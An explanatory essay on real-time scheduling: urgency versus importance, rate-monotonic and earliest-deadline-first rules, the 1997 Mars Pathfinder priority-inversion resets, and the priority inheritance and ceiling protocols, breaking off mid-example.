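# Urgency and importance in agents with competing goals: what real-time scheduling teaches

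## What urgency, importance and priority mean to a scheduler

Real-time scheduling is the branch of computer science concerned with finishing work on time. A computer that points an antenna or controls a furnace has several jobs to do and, in the simplest case, one processor to do them on, so it needs a rule for choosing which job runs next. The program that applies the rule is the scheduler. Engineers have studied such rules since the late 1960s, at first for industrial control and spacecraft, and have proved exactly when some of these rules get every job done on time. Their results are relevant to any agent with more goals than it has time for, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. Such an agent has to decide what to do next, and both urgency and importance matter to that decision.

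Urgency is how little time remains before serving a goal loses its worth. Importance, or value, is how much the agent gains by serving the goal or loses by failing to. Books on time management use the two as the axes of a grid called the Eisenhower matrix, and lecturers at UNSW, a university in Sydney, show the same grid to students of operating systems.

Urgency and importance are independent, in the sense that you cannot infer one from the other. *Utility Accrual Real-Time Scheduling Under Variable Cost Functions*, a paper on scheduling for airborne radar, calls them "typically orthogonal": the most urgent activity may be the least important, or it may be the most important. Ravindran, Li and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Time-Critical Resource Management Using Time/Utility Functions*, agree, and add that the relative worth of activities can change while the system runs. These are engineers'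 observations, not measurements, and urgency and importance probably go together in many machines. For example, the loop that keeps an aircraft stable has short deadlines and matters a great deal. The argument requires only that the most urgent activity is sometimes not the most important.

### Tasks, deadlines and locks

A task, or job, is a piece of work that needs processor time. For an agent, it is the work that serves one goal. Much of the work in control systems recurs, and Jane Liu's standard textbook (2000) calls each single piece of work a "job" and a set of related jobs a "task". In the textbook's example, a computer runs several furnaces and calculates every 100 milliseconds how much fuel, air and coolant each one needs. Suppose the first calculation becomes available at 20 milliseconds, its release time, and has to finish before the next one becomes available. Its deadline, the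 instant by which it must finish, is then 120 milliseconds, and later deadlines fall at 220, 320 and so on.

Priority is the rank a scheduler uses to choose among the tasks that are ready to run. The rank may reflect urgency, importance, a mixture of the two or historical accident, and the scheduler applies it the same way in each case.

Preemption means stopping a running task so that a higher-priority one can run, then resuming the interrupted task later. Davis, Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues explain in *A Review of Priority Assignment in Real-Time Systems* that in systems that forbid preemption, a high-priority job that arrives just after a low-priority one has started must wait for it to finish.

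Even when a system allows preemption, a high-priority task cannot always use a resource as soon as it needs it. Two tasks that change shared data at once can corrupt it, so programmers protect the data with a lock, which lets only one task use a resource at a time. The work a task does while holding the lock is called a critical section. If a high-priority task needs a lock that a low-priority task holds, it has to wait until the low-priority task releases it. This is called blocking.

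A system is overloaded when no schedule can meet every deadline. *Rate Monotonic vs. EDF* (Buttazzo, 2005) distinguishes permanent overload, where the regular work exceeds the processor's capacity, from transient overload, where some jobs run longer than planned.

### Ranking by rate and ranking by deadline

The theory of the two standard rules dates from 1973, when C. L. Liu (not the author of the textbook) and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, asked how much work a single processor can be guaranteed to finish on time. In "hard" real time the designer must guarantee that every deadline will be met, while "soft" real time requires only a statistical distribution of response times.

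Each task in their model comes round again after a fixed period T, runs for a time C on each occasion, and has to finish before its next occasion arrives, so that its deadline equals its period. The task therefore uses a fraction C/T of the processor's time. Adding up these fractions gives the utilisation:

U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ

If U is greater than 1, the tasks need more time than there is, and no rule can save every deadline.

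Rate-monotonic scheduling fixes the ranks in advance, giving tasks with shorter periods higher priority. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed ranking meets every deadline for a set of tasks, this one does too. For n tasks, rate-monotonic ranks are certain to meet every deadline as long as U is at most n(2^(1/n) − 1). This bound is about 0.83 of the processor's capacity for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, as the number of tasks grows.

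Earliest deadline first (EDF) lets the ranks change. It always runs the job with the nearest deadline. Under the same assumptions, it meets every deadline if and only if U ≤ 1.

An example from Liu and Layland's paper shows how rate-monotonic ranks lose capacity. Three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5 time units, and the two faster tasks run for 1 unit each time. All three start together, which is the worst case for the slowest. With rate-monotonic ranks, each of the faster tasks runs twice in the first 5 units, so the slowest gets only 1 unit before its deadline. If it needs 2 units, it is late, even though U is only 0.98. Under EDF it finishes on time. When the fastest task is released again at time 3, its new deadline is 6, while the slowest task's deadline is 5, so the slowest task keeps the processor and finishes at 4. Under EDF its running time can grow to about 2.08 units, when U reaches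 1.

EDF meets every deadline as long as the tasks' total utilization, U, is at most 1. To see why, suppose a job misses its deadline at time t. Liu and Layland first show that it is enough to consider cases in which the processor has been busy without a break from time 0 to t. Suppose also that it has worked only on jobs due by t. A task with period T produces at most t/T such jobs, each taking C, so together the tasks need at most t × U of processor time. Since a deadline was missed, they must have needed more than t, so U is greater than 1. If the processor also worked on jobs due after t, the same count works when it starts from the last moment one of those jobs was running.

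The rate-monotonic figure is a worst-case guarantee, and many sets of tasks do better. Buttazzo cites a statistical study in which randomly generated sets met their deadlines up to a utilisation of about 88%, and the bound rises to 100% when every period is a multiple of every shorter one. Davis and colleagues report that the vast majority of commercial real-time operating systems use fixed priorities. Buttazzo attributes the appeal of rate-monotonic priorities to how easily they can be implemented on systems without built-in support for deadlines.

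The argument for deadline order carries over to an agent with goals, but the exact numbers do not. Liu and Layland assumed that tasks repeat at constant intervals, take a constant time and do not depend on one another, and they called the constant intervals and running times perhaps the least defensible of their assumptions. An agent's tasks seldom behave like that. The argument for deadline order needs only a list of one-off jobs, all ready now, and an order that meets every deadline. If a job with a later deadline comes just before a job with an earlier one, the two can be swapped. The job with the earlier deadline then finishes sooner. The job with the later deadline finishes when the other used to, which was in time for the earlier deadline and so is in time for the later one. Repeating the swap turns any successful order into deadline order without making any job late.

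Importance has not come into any of this. Both rules rank tasks purely by time.

### An alert and a report

Suppose an agent has two tasks. An alert is worth 5, takes 1 hour and is due in 2 hours. A report is worth 100, takes 6 hours and is due in 10 hours. The agent earns a task's value if it finishes the task on time and nothing if the task is late.

If the agent does the more urgent task first, it sends the alert at hour 1 and finishes the report at hour 7, earning 105. If it does the more important task first, it finishes the report at hour 6, four hours after the alert was due, and earns 100. Starting with the report gains nothing, because the report meets its deadline in either order.

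Now suppose the alert needs 5 hours and is due in 6, while the report is unchanged. The two tasks together need 11 hours and both are due within 10, so the agent must miss one deadline. If it starts with the alert, the more urgent task, it finishes that at hour 5 but can't finish the report until hour 11, an hour late, so it earns only 5. If it starts with the report, the more important task, it earns 100.

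| | Urgency first | Importance first |
|---|---|---|
| Alert needs 1 hour, due in 2 | 105 | 100 |
| Alert needs 5 hours, due in 6 | 5 | 100 |

In both versions the alert is more urgent and the report is more important, but in only one can the agent finish both on time. When every task can meet its deadline, the agent should order tasks by deadline rather than importance, because deadline order already secures the full value of each one. During an overload, when the agent can't finish everything on time, it must use importance to decide what to drop. Similarly, according to *Utility Accrual Real-Time Scheduling Under Variable Cost Functions*, a scheduler needs to separate urgency from importance only during overloads.

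This calculation assumes that the worth of different tasks can be added together. Ravindran and colleagues point out that maximizing the sum is not always the right aim, and that in some situations it may be better to finish more activities or the single most valuable one. An agent with a different aim might drop a different task, but deadline order would still be safe whenever all the tasks can be finished on time.

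The two mistakes also differ in size. Wrongly going by importance loses 5 in the first version, while wrongly going by urgency loses 95 in the second. An agent that could not tell whether its work fitted would therefore do better here to start with the report. This depends on the example's numbers; if the small task were worth 90, needlessly putting importance first would also lose a lot of value.

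Setting priorities without regard to deadlines can waste much of a real network's capacity. Davis and colleagues describe the Controller Area Network, the shared wiring over which the electronic units in a car exchange messages. Each message carries an identifier that also sets its priority, and manufacturers had often assigned identifiers ad hoc, according to a message's content, its supplier or older designs. Many in the industry came to believe that the network could not run reliably above 35% of its capacity. Davis and colleagues tested this on 10,000 typical configurations of 80 messages each, speeding up or slowing down the network until the messages only just met their deadlines. The network could typically handle a load of 80% or more with the best priorities, but only 35% or less with ad hoc or random ones. This is not a direct test of ranking by importance, because the ad hoc identifiers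 did not stand for importance. But they performed badly because they had no relation to the deadlines, and a ranking by importance will have the same defect wherever importance and urgency are unrelated.

### Why one number cannot carry both

Most operating systems let the programmer give each task a single priority number, but engineers disagree about what it should represent. Burns and Wellings (2001), in teaching slides on real-time systems, derive a process's priority from "its temporal requirements, not its importance". *Problems with Priority Scheduling*, a programming guide from Safari Books Online, instead treats priority as an expression of how important an activity is. Its example is a computer that controls the feed rate of a band saw, updates a display and keeps a log, in descending order of priority. The example is persuasive partly because controlling the saw is presumably both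 the most urgent task and the most important, so either view would give it the highest priority.

No formula that blends the two facts into one score, such as a task's worth divided by the time left, can work in general if it scores each task only by that task's own properties. We can see why by returning to the first version of the example (the 1-hour alert and the 6-hour report) and adding an invoice worth 40, which needs 4 hours and is due in 5.

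The scheduler can finish any two of these three tasks on time. With the alert and the report, the alert has to go first, as before. The alert also has to go before the invoice, which then finishes exactly on time at hour 5. With the invoice and the report, the invoice goes first and the report finishes exactly at hour 10. So to get all three pairs right, the scores must rank the alert above the invoice and the invoice above the report.

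If the agent has all three tasks at once, they need 11 hours and it has only 10. Running them in order of those scores completes the alert and the invoice, misses the report, and earns 45. Going strictly by importance completes only the report and earns 100. The best plan is to drop the alert and do the invoice and then the report, which earns 140. The alert's deadline, value and length haven't changed, but the agent should do it first when there is one other task and drop it when there are two, so no score based on the alert alone can be right in both situations.

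The best plan first uses importance to drop the alert, then uses deadlines to put the invoice ahead of the report, although the report is worth more than twice as much. A scheduler could work this out from the whole set of tasks and write the result as new priority numbers. Those numbers would only record a decision that the scheduler had already made using every task's deadline, worth and running time.

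Even urgency alone fits badly into a fixed scale of priorities. Buttazzo notes that commercial systems typically offer no more than 256 levels. If two tasks occupy neighbouring levels and a new job arrives with a deadline between theirs, the system has to move other tasks to make room, in the worst case all of them. *Action Time Constraints*, a condensed book chapter on real-time systems, calls the translation of deadlines into priorities "very lossy", and treats relative importance as a separate factor that the scheduler has to weigh against urgency. Some schedulers therefore represent the two separately, for example by giving each task a curve that shows the value of finishing it at each possible time.

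## The Mars Pathfinder resets of 1997

A lock can make a scheduler run the wrong task even when every task has a sensible priority. If a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs, the high-priority task has to wait, and medium-priority tasks can prolong the wait by running before the low-priority one. Engineers call this priority inversion, because the medium-priority tasks in effect run ahead of the high-priority one. The best-known case happened on Mars in July 1997, when priority inversion repeatedly reset the computer of NASA's Pathfinder lander.

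### How three tasks produce an inversion

Computer scientists had known about the pattern since at least 1979, when Lampson and Redell described it in a paper on the programming language Mesa. Fred Schneider (1998) quotes their description in *Re: What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*. The pattern requires three tasks, with low, medium and high priority. The low and high tasks share a lock that the medium task doesn't use.

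1. The low task takes the lock.
2. The medium task becomes ready and preempts the low task.
3. The high task becomes ready and preempts the medium task.
4. The high task tries to take the lock and has to wait.
5. The medium task runs again. While it runs, the low task can't release the lock, so the high task can't continue.

The scheduler follows its rule at every step. In step 5 the high task is waiting for the lock, so it isn't ready to run, and the scheduler picks the medium task over the low one.

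Suppose the low task needs the lock for 1 more millisecond. If no medium task is ready to run, the high task waits 1 millisecond. This is ordinary blocking, and programmers can limit it by keeping critical sections short. If a medium task runs for 60 milliseconds first, the high task waits 61, and a second medium task that runs for 40 raises the wait to 101. Shortening the critical section would barely help, because the wait depends mostly on tasks that don't use the lock, and it has no limit if such tasks keep arriving.

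### Eight cycles a second

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, carrying a small rover called Sojourner. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission. A single processor controlled the lander and ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system from Wind River Systems. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, gives the fullest account of the resets in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997), an email he wrote that December to correct a summary already in circulation.

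The processor exchanged data with several devices over shared wiring called the 1553 bus, including the thrusters, a star scanner, a radar altimeter, accelerometers and a weather instrument, the ASI/MET. JPL had taken the bus hardware from another spacecraft, Cassini, and this hardware required the software to schedule all bus activity in a fixed cycle that repeated every 0.125 seconds.

Two tasks, bc_sched and bc_dist, ran the bus. At the start of each cycle, the hardware carried out the exchanges that bc_sched had set up during the previous cycle. When the traffic ended, bc_dist woke and distributed the resulting data to the tasks that needed it. Later in the cycle, bc_sched woke and set up the exchanges for the next cycle. Other tasks ran in the gaps, and there was normally some idle time as well.

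In every cycle, bc_sched and bc_dist each checked that the other had finished, so the start of bc_sched was a hard deadline for bc_dist.

According to Reeves, bc_sched had the highest priority of any task except one of VxWorks's own. The task that controlled entry and landing came next, followed by bc_dist. The other spacecraft functions ranked below these, and the science tasks, including imaging, image compression and the weather task, ranked lower still.

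### A lock inside a system call

Most tasks picked up bus data from shared memory, but bc_dist sent the weather task its data as messages through a pipe, a channel that VxWorks provides for passing data between tasks. A task waits for messages by calling select(), which can watch several queues at once. VxWorks keeps a list of what select() is waiting on and protects the list with a mutual exclusion semaphore, a type of lock. A programmer who calls select() may therefore not know that it uses a lock.

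On Mars, the weather task called select() and took this lock. It was releasing the lock when medium-priority tasks preempted it. Then bc_dist woke and tried to send the newest weather data through the pipe, which required the same lock, so it had to wait. More medium-priority tasks ran, keeping the weather task from finishing the release. When bc_sched woke, it detected that bc_dist had missed its deadline and declared an error, and the spacecraft reset its computer.

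So bc_dist was waiting for the very task it was trying to supply with data.

### What a reset cost

A reset restarted all the hardware and software, which released every lock and so ended the inversion. It also cancelled the activities that controllers on Earth had commanded. According to Reeves, data already in memory survived as long as the power stayed on, but the day's remaining activities had to wait until the next day.

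The reset was a drastic response to what may have been a short delay. The weather task needed only a moment on the processor to release the lock, and it would have run as soon as the medium-priority tasks paused. But bc_sched could detect only that bc_dist was late, not whether it would finish soon or never.

Records from the time give more detail on how the resets disrupted the mission. A rover plan dated 12 July (Mishkin, 1997) kept Sojourner in a safe mode for its ninth Martian day, or sol, while engineers diagnosed the "lander reset problem". No science was scheduled, and the rover was expected to send 50 packets of data, none of them images or scientific results. The second reset, on 14 July, interrupted the transmission of a panorama, but no data was lost, according to *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review. By 22 July there had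 been three resets in a week and a half, according to the same newspaper's *Pathfinder Glitch Solved, Nasa Says*.

These dates rule out 27 September, a later start date for the resets that still circulates. It appears in the introduction to Woehr's interview *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999). According to JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission*, the lander made its last successful transmission that day, so the error probably comes from confusing the two events.

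The lander missed some weather measurements before JPL repaired its software. The weather scientists' web page, *The Latest Weather Report from Mars* (1997), records that they resumed measuring around the clock only on sol 18 (22 July), after the repair. By then, the daily average air pressure had apparently passed its lowest point of the year. The scientists placed the minimum on sol 14, 15 or 16, but said that the gaps in their coverage made this "a bit uncertain".

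### Finding the fault and changing one flag

The flight software included a tool that recorded what each task did, including its use of pipes and select(). The record was too large for JPL's engineers to retrieve from Mars, so they ran the same activities repeatedly on Earth. They had already programmed bc_sched to stop the recording and print it when this error occurred. They reproduced a reset in less than 18 hours, and Reeves says the inversion was then obvious.

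The remedy was priority inheritance, under which a task that blocks a higher-priority one temporarily runs at the higher priority. With inheritance on, the weather task would have run at bc_dist's priority until it released the lock, and the medium-priority tasks could not have delayed it. VxWorks already offered inheritance as an option when a program creates a lock, so JPL only had to change the global variable that set this option for the locks inside select().

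Reeves gives four reasons why this was less simple than it looks. The variable affected every select() lock created after the change, and the team could not easily change only the lock that had caused the trouble. They therefore had to consider how the rest of the spacecraft would behave. Wind River had deliberately left inheritance off for speed, so turning it on might slow the system down. It might also change how select() itself worked.

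Wind River studied the last two questions. It concluded that the loss of speed would be minimal and that select() would behave as before, provided that only one task at a time waited on any given channel, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL looked for harm elsewhere through analysis and tests and found none. Even a change to one setting required checking the whole system, because many tasks relied on the same function.

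During this work, the controllers avoided resets by running activities one at a time. The Spokesman-Review's *Pathfinder Glitch Found* reported that they planned to send the repair on Saturday 19 July. Communication then failed for part of that weekend, and the Los Angeles Times' *JPL, Pathfinder Experience Communications Glitch Again* attributed Saturday's failure to a misconfigured antenna on Earth. The repair was in place by 22 July.

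The processor apparently had enough time but used it on the wrong tasks. The repair made it no faster, yet the lander went back to measuring the weather around the clock. In a true overload, reordering the tasks could not have saved every deadline. A JPL spokeswoman had made the resets sound like an overload, comparing them to what happens when people ask a personal computer "to do too many things at once". Load did matter, because the fault could appear only when the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. The stopgap of running one activity at a time fits either explanation, since it both lightens the load and removes the medium-priority work that the fault depended on.

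### Two accounts of the same failure

Many retellings follow *What really happened on Mars?*, an earlier and shorter email by Mike Jones (1997). Jones, who worked at Microsoft, had heard a conference talk by David Wilner, the chief technical officer of Wind River, and wrote up what he remembered. Reeves replied eight days later. Jones and Reeves agree that the failure was a priority inversion and that priority inheritance fixed it, but they differ on much of the rest.

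| | Jones | Reeves |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each reset lost data | Data already collected survived, but the day's remaining activities had to wait |
| What the lock protected | An "information bus", an area of shared memory | A list inside select() |
| What kept the weather task from running | One long communications task | Several medium-priority tasks |
| Why inheritance was off | Engineers chose to save time in a time-critical task | JPL overlooked the setting, which Wind River had left off by default |
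| How the repair reached the lander | Engineers sent a short C program, which an interpreter on board ran | Engineers sent the differences between the old and new software, and special software on board applied them |
| Why debugging tools were on board | Engineers "fortuitously" left them enabled | Engineers kept them by design, so as to fly the software they had tested |

Reeves is the more reliable source on the technical points. He led the team, and he names the functions and the order in which the weather task called them. Jones's version is third-hand, and some of its errors may have started with Reeves. Wilner consulted Reeves before the talk, but Reeves couldn't find his notes, so he "winged it" and got it wrong.

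The two accounts disagree less about data than they seem to. The Associated Press report of the second reset supports Reeves, although its information presumably also came from JPL. Jones would be right if "losses of data" included measurements the lander had no chance to make.

The disagreement about the lock affects what other engineers should learn from the case. In Jones's version, the lock guards a shared area that the spacecraft's own tasks use openly, so a careful programmer could find the danger by listing the program's locks. Such a list would have missed the lock in Reeves's version, because it was inside select(), a function that JPL had bought. Reeves says that JPL did protect several other critical data structures against inversion, so the team knew about the problem and the remedy but didn't realise that select() needed it too. He advises people who fly commercial software to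 make sure they know how it works.

Jones instead reports that the engineers decided against priority inheritance because they thought the bus task was too time-critical to spend extra time on it, and he calls this reasoning "exactly wrong". Reeves denies that anyone at JPL made a conscious decision, saying, "We just missed it." Wind River had left inheritance off to save time, so Jones may have attributed the supplier's reasoning to JPL.

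Jones's account of the repair has persisted. Hackaday's *The First Bug on Mars* (2016) still describes engineers running C code through an interpreter on the spacecraft, nearly two decades after Reeves said they had not. In his interview with Woehr, Reeves called changing a spacecraft's software in flight "standard procedure".

### Urgent tasks above the landing

Jones says the tasks' priorities reflected their "relative urgency", and the order Reeves gives mostly supports this. According to JPL, the mission's main purpose was to demonstrate a cheap way to deliver instruments and a rover to the surface of Mars. The whole mission depended on the landing. If the priorities had reflected importance, we would expect the landing task to rank first, but bc_sched ranked above it.

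It made sense to run bc_sched before the landing task because the bus needed new instructions every eighth of a second. If the landing task had gone first, bc_sched could have missed a cycle, and with it the exchange of data with the spacecraft's instruments. Running bc_sched first delayed the landing task only briefly, since bc_sched takes up a small part of each cycle in Reeves's diagram.

The radar altimeter and the accelerometers sent their readings over the bus, but that would at most make the bus as important as the landing. The same reasoning applies to bc_dist, which distributed those readings but ranked below the landing task. Reeves doesn't explain the order, so we can't tell whether the landing task ranked above bc_dist because it was more urgent or because it was more important.

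Neither a ranking by urgency nor one by importance would have prevented the resets. A ranking by importance could also have put the weather task at the bottom and other work between it and bc_dist, and the shared lock would then have caused the same inversion. The fixed ranks did not account for changes in the weather task's urgency. While it held the lock, finishing its work was as urgent as any task waiting for the lock.

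### Whether the team was right to put the fault off

JPL's engineers also had more to do than they had time for. They saw a reset before the landing, could not reproduce it, and gave it a lower priority than the entry and landing software. Reeves insists that they ran out of time, and that they neither forgot the fault nor considered it unimportant.

Reeves defends the choice, concluding that "We had our priorities right." The team knew that the computer would reset if the fault came back, and had designed the spacecraft to recover. It had built and tested the ability to go through several resets during the descent through the atmosphere. The lander could also have deployed the rover and carried out a 60-day mission with a broken radio receiver. Reeves says these safeguards allowed the team to give such problems a lower priority.

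Jones gives a less flattering account. He reports Wilner as saying that one or two resets had occurred during months of preflight testing, and that the engineers, in a very human "response of denial", decided that they probably didn't matter and blamed a hardware glitch. But Jones finds it understandable that they concentrated on the landing, since a failure there would have lost the mission, while the spacecraft could recover from a reset on the surface. So he criticises the engineers more for explaining the fault away than for putting the landing first.

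Reeves's defence has a weak point here, because before the landing the team knew the symptom but not the cause. It could be confident that the computer would restart after this error, but not that an unexplained fault would never do anything worse. Its tests also hadn't covered the conditions that the lander met on Mars. *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) quotes Lloyd Keith, a JPL engineer, as saying that the team had tested all the tasks at high rates, "but not all at once". The fault became more likely to appear because, according to Reeves, data arrived from the surface faster than anyone had expected and the lander did more science than the team had planned for.

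A reset was also more worrying at some moments than at others. Rob Manning, in *Pathfinder's Mars Landing*, recalls an odd message from the spacecraft half an hour before it was due to enter the atmosphere. It suggested that the computer might be running an old version of the landing software. The team had barely ten minutes to send a reboot command, and didn't want to send one unless it was certain. The engineers then found a late colleague's name in the filler text the spacecraft was transmitting. Only the new version contained that name, so they left the computer alone. Reeves's team had tested resets during the descent, and the spacecraft might well have survived one, but the engineers clearly wanted to avoid an unnecessary reboot at that point.

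Still, the engineers seem to have worked in the right order, and that would be true even if the landing had failed. The landing software mattered more, because a failure there could have ended the mission, while the resets led to some days of reduced work. It was also more urgent, because the team was still designing, testing and sending new landing software during the seven-month flight, and that work would have been useless after 4 July. The reset fault could wait, because JPL could change the software after the landing, and did so within three weeks. The engineers therefore did not have to choose between the more urgent task and the more important one.

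## Priority inheritance and priority ceilings: the 1990 protocols

Priority inheritance, which JPL switched on to repair Pathfinder, is one of several remedies for priority inversion. An older one appears in the paper that first described the problem. *Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa* (Lampson and Redell, 1980) describes the design of the tools for running several processes at once in Pilot, an operating system for a personal computer. Programs on Pilot protected shared data with monitors. A monitor is a set of procedures that only one process at a time can execute, so entering a monitor amounts to taking a lock.

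Lampson and Redell described the five steps that later occurred on Mars. Their simple remedy was to give each monitor the priority of the highest-priority process that ever enters it. Any process inside the monitor runs at that priority until it leaves, so a medium-priority process can't preempt a low-priority one that is using data the high-priority process may need. They also mentioned the language Modula, which turned off interrupts whenever a process entered a monitor, so nothing could preempt the process.

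They did not think every system needed the remedy, because it takes some time and the inversion may be rare. The inversion can't happen at all if only processes with adjacent priorities share a monitor, because no process then ranks between them.

Both remedies make other tasks wait even when no high-priority task needs the lock. A low-priority task in a long critical section delays every other task under Modula's rule, including urgent ones that never use the shared data. Under Lampson and Redell's rule, it delays every task at or below the monitor's priority, and the programmer must also work out in advance which processes use each monitor.

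### Raising the priority only when someone waits

Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, analysed a method that raises a task's priority only when a higher-priority task is actually waiting for it. They assume a single processor and tasks with fixed priorities. Their basic protocol has four rules:

1. The ready task with the highest priority runs. If it requests a lock that another task holds, it waits. When the holder releases the lock, the highest-priority task waiting for it wakes up.
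2. A task normally runs at its own priority. While it holds a lock that higher-priority tasks are waiting for, it runs at the highest of their priorities. When it leaves the critical section, it returns to the priority it had on entering.
3. Inheritance is transitive. If the high task is waiting for the medium task, and the medium task is waiting for the low task, then the low task inherits the high task's priority.
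4. A task preempts another if its priority is higher than the other's current priority, including any priority the other has inherited.

The last sentence of rule 2 works when a task holds one lock at a time, but can fail when it holds two.

Suppose a low-priority task starts at time 0, takes a lock at 1 millisecond, needs it for 4 milliseconds, and then has 1 more millisecond of work. A high-priority task arrives at 3 milliseconds, runs for 1 millisecond and then needs the same lock for 2 milliseconds. A medium-priority task arrives at 5 milliseconds, needs 10 milliseconds and uses no lock.

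| Time (ms) | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low runs, taking the lock at 1 | The same |
| 3–4 | High runs, then requests the lock | The same |
| 4–5 | Low runs | Low runs at High's priority |
| 5–6 | Medium preempts Low | Low keeps running and releases the lock |
| 6–8 | Medium runs | High runs and finishes |
| 8–15 | Medium runs and finishes | Medium runs |
| 15–16 | Low runs and releases the lock | Medium runs |
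| 16–18 | High runs and finishes | Medium runs and finishes |
| 18–19 | Low finishes | Low finishes |

Inheritance cuts the high task's wait for the lock from 12 milliseconds to 2, so the task finishes at 8 milliseconds instead of 18. If its deadline were at 12, it would meet that deadline only with inheritance. The processor does the same 19 milliseconds of work either way.

The medium task finishes 3 milliseconds later than before. It spends 2 of those waiting for the high task, which outranks it anyway, and 1 waiting for the low task, even though they share no lock. Sha and colleagues call this second wait push-through blocking. It is unavoidable under inheritance, because if the medium task ran at that point, it would again delay the high task.

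### How long the high task can wait

Priority inheritance limits priority inversion but does not prevent it. *Priority Inversion and Its Prevention* (Babaoglu, Marzullo and Schneider, 1990) defines an inversion as any wait, directly or through other tasks, for a task with lower priority. By that definition, the high task's remaining 2 milliseconds of waiting are still an inversion.

They also show how a scheduler could prevent inversions altogether, by giving a task a resource only if the task is certain to finish with it before any higher-priority task could request it. Unlike priority inheritance, this method requires knowing in advance how long each task will hold each resource and the earliest time at which each task might next request it.

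Sha and colleagues prove that if n lower-priority tasks could block a task, and m locks could be involved, the task's remaining wait lasts at most min(n, m) critical sections.

Each lower-priority task can cause at most one of these waits. It may be inside a critical section when the high task arrives, but once it leaves, its priority drops below the high task's. It then can't run, and so can't take another lock, until the high task finishes. Each lock can also cause at most one wait, because only one lower-priority task at a time can be in a critical section that the lock protects, and that task can't block the high task again after it leaves.

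For example, with four locks and three lower-priority tasks, the high-priority task waits for at most three critical sections. If the three tasks' longest critical sections take 2, 3 and 5 milliseconds, it waits at most 10 milliseconds in total.

The proof assumes that a task never suspends itself, for instance to wait for a disk, since that would give lower-priority tasks another chance to take locks. It also assumes that something other than the protocol prevents deadlock. The proof limits the number of critical sections a task can wait for, so it gives a limit in milliseconds only if every critical section has a limited length. If a task never releases its lock, a high-priority task that needs it will wait forever, even if the holder has inherited the higher priority.

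### Deadlock and chained blocking

In a deadlock, tasks wait for one another in a circle, so none of them can continue. Inheritance doesn't prevent this. Suppose a high task and a low task both use locks A and B:

1. The low task takes B.
2. The high task preempts it and takes A.
3. The high task requests B and has to wait. The low task inherits its priority and runs.
4. The low task requests A and has to wait.

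Raising the low task's priority can't help now, because the task isn't ready to run. Programmers can avoid the deadlock by making every task take the locks in the same order. If the low task had to take A before B, it would already hold A when the high task requested it, and the high task would wait without holding anything the low task needed.

A fixed order does not prevent chained blocking, in which a task has to wait for several critical sections one after another. Suppose the high task needs A and then B, the medium task needs only B, and the low task needs only A:

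1. The low task takes A.
2. The medium task preempts it and takes B.
3. The high task preempts the medium task, requests A and waits for the low task to release it.
4. The high task takes A, uses it and releases it. It then requests B and waits for the medium task to release it.

If the low task still needs A for 3 milliseconds and the medium task still needs B for 4, the high task waits a total of 7 milliseconds. With ten lower-priority tasks and ten locks, it might wait for ten critical sections, the maximum under the min(n, m) limit.

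### Priority ceilings

Sha and colleagues' second method, the priority ceiling protocol, removes both faults by sometimes making a task wait for a lock that is free. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the priority of the highest-priority task that may ever use it. A task can take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks currently hold. Otherwise it waits, and the task holding the lock with the highest ceiling inherits the waiting task's priority.

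In the deadlock example, the high task uses both locks, so both ceilings equal its priority. The low task takes B as before. When the high task requests A, its priority only equals B's ceiling, so it has to wait even though A is free. The low task inherits the high task's priority, takes A, finishes with both locks and releases them. The high task can then take both.

In the chained example, the low task holds A, whose ceiling is the high task's priority. The medium task therefore can't take B. When the high task arrives and requests A, it waits 3 milliseconds for the low task. B is then free, so the high task avoids the other 4 milliseconds of waiting.

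The same reasoning shows why no task ever waits for more than one critical section. Suppose a medium task and a low task could both block a high task. Both must already hold locks when the high task arrives, and the low task must have taken its lock first, since it could not otherwise have run ahead of the medium task. The medium task could take its own lock only because its priority was higher than the ceiling of every lock the low task held. The high task's priority is higher still, so neither it nor any task above it ever uses those locks, and the low task can't block the high task.

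Deadlock is impossible for a similar reason. A task can take a lock while other tasks hold locks only if it outranks every task that uses those locks, so it will never request them itself. The tasks it has preempted can't take any more locks until it finishes, so no circle of waiting tasks can form.

The drawback is some unnecessary waiting, which Sha and colleagues call ceiling blocking. In the chained example, the medium task must wait for B although no task holds it. If the high task had never arrived, the wait would have achieved nothing. Sha and colleagues suggest refinements that avoid some of these waits, but the ones they analyse do not shorten the longest possible wait. Like Lampson and Redell's remedy, the protocol also requires advance knowledge of which tasks may use each lock.

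In practice, engineers returned to a remedy very close to the 1980 one. Locke wrote in *Priority Inheritance* (2002) that no commercial operating system offered the full ceiling protocol, because it was expensive to implement. Several standards instead include a simpler version that raises a task's priority to the lock's ceiling as soon as the task takes the lock. Roitzsch's lecture slides, *Resource Access Protocols*, describe another simplification, where a task doesn't start until every lock it will need is free. The longest possible wait is the same as under the full protocol.

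### Adding the wait to the deadline test

In their test for rate-monotonic priorities, Liu and Layland assumed that tasks never wait for one another's locks. The ceiling protocol limits each task's wait to one critical section, so Sha and colleagues could add that wait to the test.

Number the tasks in order of priority, so that task 1 has the shortest period. Let Bᵢ be the longest time for which a lower-priority task can block task i. To find it, the designer looks at the critical sections of lower-priority tasks, keeps those whose lock has a ceiling at or above task i's priority, and takes the longest. Every task meets its deadlines if, for each i from 1 to n:

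C₁/T₁ + … + Cᵢ/Tᵢ + Bᵢ/Tᵢ ≤ i(2^(1/i) − 1)

The terms up to Cᵢ/Tᵢ cover the work of task i and every task above it. The extra term accounts for the wait as if it were Bᵢ more work for task i. B is zero for the lowest-priority task because there is no task below it to block it.

Sha and colleagues give an example with periods of 2, 4 and 8 and running times of 1, 1 and 2. Tasks 1 and 2 can each wait for 1 unit. Each period is a multiple of the shorter ones, so the limit on the right-hand side rises to 1. The three sums are:

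- Task 1: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1
- Task 2: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1
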